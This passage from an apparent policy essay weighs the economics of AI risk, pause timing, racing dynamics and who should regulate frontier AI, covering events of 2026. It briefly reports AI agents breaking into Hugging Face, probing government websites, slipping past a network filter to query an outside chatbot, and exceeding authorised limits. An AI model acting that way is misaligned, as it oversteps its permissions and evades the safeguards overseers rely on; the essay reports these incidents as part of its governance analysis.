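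How rich that is depends on γ, a parameter for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the table, today's consumption is 1.

| γ | Utility | Consumption when it is best to stop | Years of AI | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 54.6 | 40 | 67% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 1.57 | 4.5 | 96% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 1.27 | 2.4 | 98% |

With γ at 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. With γ at 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and utility can't rise above 7 however rich people become. Raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the length of the run to about a ninth. Testing an AI model can't determine which value to use. People's ordinary financial choices offer some evidence about γ, and economists mostly favour values above 1, but applying those choices to a gamble with everybody's lives requires a further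 judgement.

The answer is just as sensitive to δ. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so it is best to stop immediately whatever γ is. Doubling the risk therefore cuts the best time to continue from 40 years to zero. Jones says he made both risk figures up, and the rough disaster estimate in the discussion of capability thresholds could be wrong by a factor of 81. So we can't use the model to set a date for stopping, but it does show what someone must believe to favour going on.

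Believing that AI will bring enormous wealth is not enough to justify a large risk. In a second version of the model, AI carries a one-time risk when people adopt it, and consumption would grow by 2% a year without it. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because it can raise utility from 6 to 7 at most, and ordinary growth would in time provide half the value of that increase.

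Longer lives justify much more risk in this model than faster growth alone. If the AI produces 10% growth and also cuts the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

### Whose gain and whose risk

The figures above are for an average American. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would do best to run the AI for about 11 years. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years of consumption and would want to stop immediately. They can't each choose their own level of risk, because the same disaster would kill both. The calculation also assumes everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. For people who would get none of the growth, g is zero, and no added risk of death is worth it unless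 AI also improves their health.

People who do not yet exist also have a stake. Jones points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people disagree, because extinction would also prevent future generations from being born.

Discounting the future less gives later people more weight. Jones finds that this lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% in the case of infinite wealth with γ at 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because future generations would gain from longer lives. Part of that increase comes from population growth, since births stay the same while deaths fall. In an example with a stable population, doubling the length of life still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

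These figures are based on a choice between using the AI now and never using it. If people could instead launch a safer system twenty years later, nearly all future generations would still get their longer lives, so concern for them would favour waiting.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area when the damage would be irreversible. They showed that if better information is coming, irreversibility is a reason to hold back, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Going ahead gives up the chance to use what people learn later.

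A new AI model might have a 90% chance of being safe and worth 10, and a 10% chance of being unsafe and doing permanent harm valued at −50. Using it immediately is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so it passes the marginal rule. Delaying use for a month to run tests that reliably detect an unsafe model might reduce the value by 1. Testing first is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average, twice as much.

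The tests don't have to be very good. If they catch a share q of unsafe models and never reject a safe one, testing first is worth 3 + 5q, which is better than using the model at once whenever q is above 20%. But if people could repair the harm at a loss of 2, using the model at once would be worth 8.8, more than the 8 that perfect tests would give. Harm in self-improving systems can be hard to repair because successors may inherit a flaw, as later generations of Hyperagents inherited the skipping of certificate checks.

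The case for a pause depends on what people will do during it, because a month in which nobody learns or fixes anything is simply a loss of 1. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. Houlden later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is the better choice in some cases.

Other dangers also continue while people wait. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching a powerful AI against the chance that some other catastrophe comes first. In this model, the best time to launch is when the relative increase in the chance of a safe launch from another year of safety work no longer exceeds the chance of another catastrophe that year. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

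### The case against a long delay

Waiting looks more harmful if AI could prevent most ordinary deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching a superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and he counts only the interests of people alive now.

Without superintelligence, he gives the average person another 40 years. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now increases life expectancy when

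*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Most of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%.

This is again a choice between now and never, but Bostrom goes on to models that allow a delay. While people wait, 2.5% of them die each year, and safety research reduces the risk of a launch by a constant proportion. From his formula it follows that they should launch once the risk has fallen to

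*(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)*

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch, m₁ is the much lower rate after it, and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. With his death rates, this gives the following.

| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
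| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The starting risk affects how long people should wait to launch the system, but not how much risk they should accept when they do. The acceptable risk depends on how fast research makes the system safer. If progress is very slow, the best choice in the model is to launch at a very high risk, because most people alive now would die before the risk fell much. A 3% yearly discount rate lengthens the wait somewhat, and a better quality of life after launch shortens it.

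Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a powerful system first exists, when researchers can study the system itself and use its help. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying the system widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the best length for the pause depends on their results. Arrow and Fisher's argument applies here too, at the point when there is most to learn.

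The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström strongly objects to leaving out future people. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also argues that the calculation ignores what people actually want, since hardly anyone would accept a substantial chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a very long life. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a case for acceleration whatever its caveats. The reply, apparently from Bostrom, was that he does not endorse this perspective as the whole truth, but that it is worth working out because it may belong in a more complex view.

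Averaging over everyone alive also hides who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a launch that killed 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would pass the first test, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Few people would call this an improvement. The later models give less value to extra years in an already long life, so they justify less risk, but they still add up gains and losses across people who never agreed to share them.

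His argument is stronger as a warning that delays also harm people and that a pause can go wrong. Work might move to less careful developers, or better chips might accumulate during the pause and make progress more abrupt when it ends. But the argument does little to justify skipping a few weeks of a company's testing. In his model, each person has about a 0.3% chance of dying during a six-week delay, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.3 percentage points.

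### How competition changes the calculation

So far, one decision-maker has weighed the gains and risks for everybody, but a company in a race also has to consider what its competitors will do if it stops. At λ = 10, a step that gains 20 but adds 4 points of risk scores 20 − 40 = −20, so it isn't worth taking. If competitors would soon add three of those four points anyway, the company may count only the remaining one, and the step then scores 20 − 10 = 10. If every company reasons this way, none of them will stop.

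*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far such a race would erode precautions. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

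If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, at

*s = μ / (e × n)*

or at full safety if this is above 1. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, they settle at a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. A team that kept to full safety by itself would make itself less likely to win and leave the outcome to a less careful competitor.

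The table gives the chance of disaster with μ at 1, including cases in which the teams know more.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, less enmity between teams reduces the danger in every case. Adding teams usually increases it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a competitor close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. This partly supports Anthropic's reluctance to publish the details of its speed-up. But the model leaves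 out regulators and evaluators, who need information about a race to restrain it.

The model also assumes a single winner and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, while real companies release one AI system after another and can copy each other's precautions. Anthropic's "Race to the Top" relies on this copying, with Anthropic setting an example that puts pressure on other companies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when recruits tell competitors they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those competitors become more interested in that practice. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic also draws other companies into a race to superintelligence. A company in second place could set the same example.

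Even without competitors, a developer may accept more risk than is good for everyone. Binder warns that selfish people, even if they value their own survival, should be willing to take larger gambles than humanity as a whole. Presumably they don't consider the people who would live after them.

### The stops of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice within about two months. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deploying its latest models, Axios reported on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

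According to the Press Trust of India, the second stop followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident additional safeguards were in place.

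At the end of September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

In each case OpenAI responded to misbehaviour it had already seen, and decided for itself what to stop and when. A pause of fixed length, such as two weeks, is easy to check but may end before anyone has solved the problem. Pausing until the company is confident in new safeguards fits the problem better, but outsiders can't tell when it has met that condition. Shelving a release also doesn't prevent a model from helping to build its successor inside the company. Even a training pause may barely change the overall pace if researchers move to other models, as they seem to have done when OpenAI restricted its work on Astra.

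On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. The delay did not follow an incident. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company wanted time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, was moving more than 100 others, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

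This pause comes closer to Arrow and Fisher's advice, because the company has said what it will do with the time. But it also gives competitors time to catch up. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Bostrom describes this kind of pause as a leader "burning" its lead, and considers it relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. That also means it can't last long when the lead is short.

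But nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor any test for deciding when security and alignment are good enough. According to the blog, Anthropic's stock market prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to investors. The blogger accepts that there probably was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble.

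Anthropic's other new restriction does have a fixed length. The company must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Mathur reports that Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may extend it. The wait does not apply to security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use, and Tech Trenches points out that the company decides which work counts. For instance, a tool that makes models follow instructions more reliably could be useful for both safety and capability.

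If Anthropic finished a frontier model every 90 days, the 14-day wait would keep each new model out of capability research for about 16% of the time until the next one. Research would slow by less than that, because people and older models would keep working. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would keep each new model out for between two-thirds and all of that time. The 14-day wait is also shorter than the months-long pauses that tend to be optimal in Bostrom's models, though those pauses apply to the general deployment of a far more powerful system.

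### The promise to pause

None of these stops followed from a rule that set in advance what would trigger the stop, how long it would last and who would confirm that it could end. Before February 2026, Anthropic came closer with a policy of pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, whatever other companies did.

Making such a promise early lets a company choose its stopping point under less pressure. When a dangerous model is nearly ready, the company has already spent the money, its competitors are close, and its staff want to see the work in use. Each of these makes a further step look better than it would have looked a year before. An early promise can also reassure competitors, since teams in the race model cut their precautions partly because they expect others to do the same.

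Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had long promoted policies of this kind, defended the decision to drop the promise. He had hoped voluntary commitments would build support for regulation that bound every company, but there was far too little political will to slow AI down for safety. Without that will, he argued, a company that commits itself to too much can do harm, because careful developers would fall behind while careless ones continued. He also thought the old policy gave a company a strong reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since it would then have to stop immediately. He had always regarded the original policy as a first version and expected large revisions.

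His argument about competitors depends on how much more dangerous they are than the leader and how likely they are to stop if the leader does. Suppose a careful leader has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and its closest competitor has a 15% chance. If the leader stops and the competitor takes over, the risk triples. Stopping therefore lowers the overall risk only if the competitor is more than two-thirds likely to stop too. If the competitor is just as careful as the leader, any chance of persuading it to stop is enough. Companies therefore have an interest in believing that their competitors are much more dangerous than themselves.

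Critics replied that the chance of persuading others also depends on what the company says and does. One argued that if competition had forced Anthropic to give up a promise it believed in, the company should have said so as loudly as possible and called for a pause that covered everyone. Karnofsky did write that these decisions can't be left to companies, but another critic complained that he had buried the point in a long post.

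They also objected to how Anthropic had presented the promise. One critic recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Others said that people had made career decisions because of it. They argued that if Anthropic could drop the promise whenever its leaders thought a pause unwise, it had never been a commitment. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, and that his own earlier writing had suggested escape clauses for when a less careful competitor was close to building a more capable model.

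An escape clause written at the start would have answered much of this criticism, because everyone would have known how little the promise covered. But if every company promises to stop only when all the others do, they can all keep their promises without anyone stopping. Tech Trenches called an earlier pledge by Anthropic, which applied only if every competitor did the same, "a pledge that never has to be kept". Such promises can still help if a common trigger brings them into force together and someone other than the companies confirms that each has stopped.

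## Who has the authority to decide

Somebody must have the authority to confirm that a company has stopped, set the risk limit, decide how much risk a given gain justifies, and revise the limit or the tradeoff later. In 2026 developers made most of these decisions themselves. Four other groups have a claim to share in them.

| | What they know | What they gain if development continues | What they can enforce | To whom they answer |
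|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The most about their own models | Revenue, wealth, prestige | An immediate stop to their own work | Boards, and the law where it applies |
| Boards and shareholders | What managers tell them | Higher share prices | Replacing managers | Shareholders, courts |
| Outside evaluators | What their access allows | Access and influence | Nothing beyond publishing or leaving | Their own boards and funders |
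| Governments | Little without help from developers | Growth, tax, military advantage | Fines and bans within their territory | Their own voters and courts |
| People exposed to the risk | Their own priorities | Cheaper services, better medicine, perhaps longer lives | Votes and lawsuits | Nobody |

### Developers

Developers see a model's failures first and can act within hours, while legislation takes months or years. Laws written too early may also aim at the wrong dangers. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei explained that Anthropic had at first supported only transparency laws because stricter ones risked adding pointless paperwork while missing the most important risks.

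But knowing how large a risk is doesn't give a developer special insight into how much risk other people should bear. The developer also keeps much of the gain, while others would bear most of the harm from a disaster. Suppose a further step in AI research would be worth $100 billion, of which the developer keeps $40 billion, and carries a 1% chance of doing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, twice the benefit, so the step isn't worth taking. But shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) values Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at its stock market listing. Shareholders in a company of that size would expect to lose $15 billion and gain $40 billion, so they would want to go ahead.

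The same mismatch can make a company too cautious. If the risk were 0.1% and the developer kept only $1 billion of the benefit, the step would be worth taking for society as a whole, but the developer's shareholders would expect to lose $1.5 billion and would refuse. The mismatch shrinks for the worst disasters, which would kill the shareholders too.

Amodei accepts part of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays on slowing AI development, Amodei (2026) writes that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom that worsens the risks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that Amodei can't reconcile his moral concerns with his self-interest, and points out that he was not worried enough to delay the company's listing.

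### Boards, shareholders and a stock market listing

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. The law lets directors give up profit for safety but hardly forces them to. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, so anyone else who thinks the directors have accepted too much risk cannot sue on that ground. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

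Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep investors from replacing directors who put the company's mission first. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and are meant to elect most of the board. However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's experience in November 2023 suggests a second weakness, which is that a board can have what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority without real authority. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its formal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and the board reinstated him.

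Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. A listed company must make regular disclosures to investors and can be sued if they are misleading, so some statements about safety now carry a legal risk that a blog post doesn't. In an amended prospectus, for example, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet its threshold for AI-driven research. But those disclosures cover risks to investors, which are much narrower than risks to everyone.

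A listing also means that the share price reflects investors' reactions to the company's decisions every trading day. The Straits Times reports that the shares fell below their $83 offer price in the week before Amodei announced the training delay, and were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. This is only weak evidence that investors don't automatically punish caution, since the prospectus had already disclosed a delay. Investors can also accept a six-week delay much more easily than a long halt when the company has hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts to pay for.

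Some shareholders might favour more caution than the managers do. A pension fund that owns a small stake in nearly every listed company would lose money on its other holdings if an AI disaster damaged the economy. But such funds know little about any one model, and each has only a small share of the votes.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators such as METR have less to gain from a favourable verdict than the company they evaluate. Those embedded in a company can also check whether it follows its own rules "at the level of nuts and bolts", as Amodei put it in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Their main weakness is that they can't make anyone act on what they find. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

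Evaluators also depend on the company for access, and Anthropic decided which non-public details METR could publish. thezvi observes that companies have not given evaluators quite the employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect intellectual property. HotAir argues that the evaluators belong to the same movement as Anthropic and are only formally independent of it. HotAir offers no evidence that this changed any of METR's findings, and METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May. Still, few people outside the industry can do this work, and people move between companies, evaluators and funders, so the field needs clear rules on conflicts of interest.

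### Governments and the people exposed

Only a government can make every developer within its territory stop. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models on national security grounds. The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. The US government therefore already has some power to block a model, but it had published no limit that anyone could check its decisions against.

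Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new expert agency with rules set by Congress. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has instead suggested an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. An agency would answer more directly to elected officials, while an industry body might more easily hire people who understand the models.

A country that leads in AI may gain military and economic power, so its government might accept risks that its neighbours would refuse. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if its government alone set the risk limit for American companies, most of the people exposed to a global catastrophe would have no vote on that limit.

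Those people know better than anyone how much they value safety, income or a cure for a disease, but they know almost nothing about the risk. Lawsuits help only after the harm, and only if someone survives to sue and the company can pay. Elections decide many questions at once. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's midterm elections, and that candidates who had promised tougher rules on data centres won governorships from Texas to Ohio and Georgia. These results suggest that voters care about AI, but we can infer little from opposition to a nearby data centre about what risk of catastrophe they would accept.

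Developers can estimate the risk and evaluators can check the estimate, but neither has a good claim to decide how much risk to impose on everybody else. An elected government has a better claim, at least for its own citizens. Amodei's proposals for a law divide the work roughly this way.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published his outline on 30 November. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead, because AI has great benefits, and because he thinks people can build it safely. He proposes a law for frontier companies with five elements:

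- **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when it starts training the model or using it internally, as well as before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
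- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could work for the government or for a licensed private organisation.
- **A waiting period.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt.
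- **Capability thresholds.** An agency would decide what safety and security a company needs at each level of capability, and could block models that lacked them.

In September Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because, as Parekh explains, they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap only slows the company down. Amodei suggests that the agency could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models.

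The power to block is the largest change. Parekh calls the second and fifth principles together "something close to a license to train", because the agency could stop a training run even without imminent danger. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, which would make them easier to challenge than June's informal restrictions. Anthropic had already proposed binding rules with civil penalties in June. According to Quartz (2026), the penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

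The outline says who should set the risk limit, but it gives no values for the thresholds, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes. Leaving them out is reasonable if the agency is to choose them, but it makes the plan hard to judge, since the same law could stop nearly every new model or none, depending on the values chosen.

Amodei also wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Keeping liability makes sense because a regulator may miss conduct that a court later finds careless. But the $20 trillion example suggests that liability is a weak deterrent when the damage could be many times what the company is worth.

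Some critics think all this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Under a ban, elected politicians would set the limit rather than an agency. The ban would apply even if such a system became safe, and someone would still have to define "superintelligent" precisely enough for a court.

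### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's position changed during 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes the company's June proposal as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the main contents of state AI laws and then stop states from making their own. The proposal would also strengthen CAISI as the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The institute objected that OpenAI had worked out the override of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessing bodies on which everything else depends.

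On 9 September, after break-ins by its agents, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, these would include testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and OpenAI would support state laws until Congress acted. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists evaluation "gates" that a model would have to pass before deployment. OpenAI did not name a specific bill.

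Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed international standards for how to measure capabilities and progress in recursive self-improvement, when human overseers must review automated research, and how to classify and report incidents. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) explains that each government would decide whether and how to adopt them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* adds that the standards would not automatically create licences or mandatory reviews before release.

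The two September proposals can work together, with national laws imposing duties and international standards supplying the measurements. Common measurements would help countries compare risks, which they can't do if they define an incident differently. But nobody could use the standards to stop a developer in a country that ignored them. OpenAI also wants global agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop", which technical standards alone can't determine.

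OpenAI's essay of 30 November proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, but it doesn't settle who decides either. Parekh points out that it names no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. On the same day, Altman wrote in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether competitors followed comparable standards. Competitors could agree on a pace among themselves, but Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

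### Objections to a powerful regulator

In Hyperdimensional, Ball supports embedded evaluators, audits and incident disclosure, but opposes restricting the ordinary use of AI in AI research. He argues that the abilities that make AI dangerous often also make it useful. A model that is better at synthetic biology could help make a weapon or a treatment, and a model that finds software flaws is finding flaws that attackers could already use.

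Ball wrote before Amodei's second essay, but his objection applies to the waiting period, which would delay even research that people direct closely. The objection is weaker here than it would be against a ban, because researchers could keep using older models and safety work would probably continue with the new one. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people can learn about a model in 60 to 90 days that they can't learn while using it.

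Another risk is that the regulator serves the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few large companies have a lot at stake in each rule and can afford to lobby over it, while each member of the public has only a little at stake. Fixed compliance costs also favour large companies. A cost of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half of revenue for one that earns $100 million.

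Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects that incumbents will write the rules for frontier companies and that those rules will keep others out.

Amodei answers that the rules would apply only, or mostly, to frontier companies, so small firms would escape the cost. That depends on the computing threshold the law sets. In HotAir, a critic claims that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress covers models trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, though today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. If so, the law would cover models trained with a hundredth of the computing power of the leading ones. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Congress could fix this by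 setting a higher threshold, but a start-up that reached the frontier would still face the full cost.

The risk that companies will capture a regulator is a good reason to limit its discretion, for instance by requiring it to publish its thresholds and reasons, letting courts review its decisions, and restricting staff moves between the agency and the companies. It is a weaker reason to leave decisions with the companies, because that would give them the same control they could gain through capture.

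HotAir also objects that an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to half of such a lead if research stopped completely. In practice it would use less, because research with older models would continue, but the losses could build up over several models. Amodei's plan therefore includes tighter export controls on chips, and the rest of the plan can last only if those controls work.

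### What binds developers now

| Rule | Status | Who sets the risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 | The developer proposes one, and the Commission can demand more safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The developer |
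| Illinois' SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | The developer |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | The developer |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. The Commission could in time establish a limit through its decisions in individual cases. Its powers over a model that a company uses only for its own research are less clear, because most of the duties concern models on the EU market.

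California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the highest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times as much.

A law that enforces companies' own commitments also gives them a reason to word those commitments carefully. Thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, "for real". OpenAI also has a separate framework for the Californian and European rules, which covers models used only inside the company in some cases but not all. This gap matters for self-improvement because much of it happens before a model's release.

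New York came closer to setting a limit. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor negotiated a version without that ban, closer to California's law. Amodei groups Illinois' law with the other two as transparency laws, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents.

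California also passed two laws on evaluators in September. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), SB 813 has a state agency set criteria for approving independent evaluators but doesn't oblige developers to hire one. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, who must meet independence standards. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. These laws may produce better evaluators, but neither gives evaluators the power to stop a developer from going ahead.

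President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord might help directors and auditors learn more about the risks, but a company that broke it would face only embarrassment.

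### Combining many people's judgements

If the public is to decide how fast AI should develop, someone has to turn millions of opinions into one decision. Majority voting can fail to do this even with three voters and three options:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fast | Slow | Halt |
| Ben | Slow | Halt | Fast |
| Chloe | Halt | Fast | Slow |

Chloe would like to halt development, but thinks that if it continues, slowing down would only help less careful countries. Two of the three people prefer fast development to slow, two prefer slow development to a halt, and two prefer a halt to fast development, so whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer another.

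Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the result, even without having a vote. If the first vote is between fast and slow, fast wins and then loses to halt. If the first vote is between slow and halt, slow wins and then loses to fast. If the first vote is between halt and fast, halt wins and then loses to slow.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. Suppose people may rank three or more options in any order, and we want a method that always combines their rankings into a consistent group ranking. We also want it to put fast above slow if everyone does, and to base the group's choice between fast and slow only on how people rank those two. The only methods that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator, whose ranking always becomes the group's.

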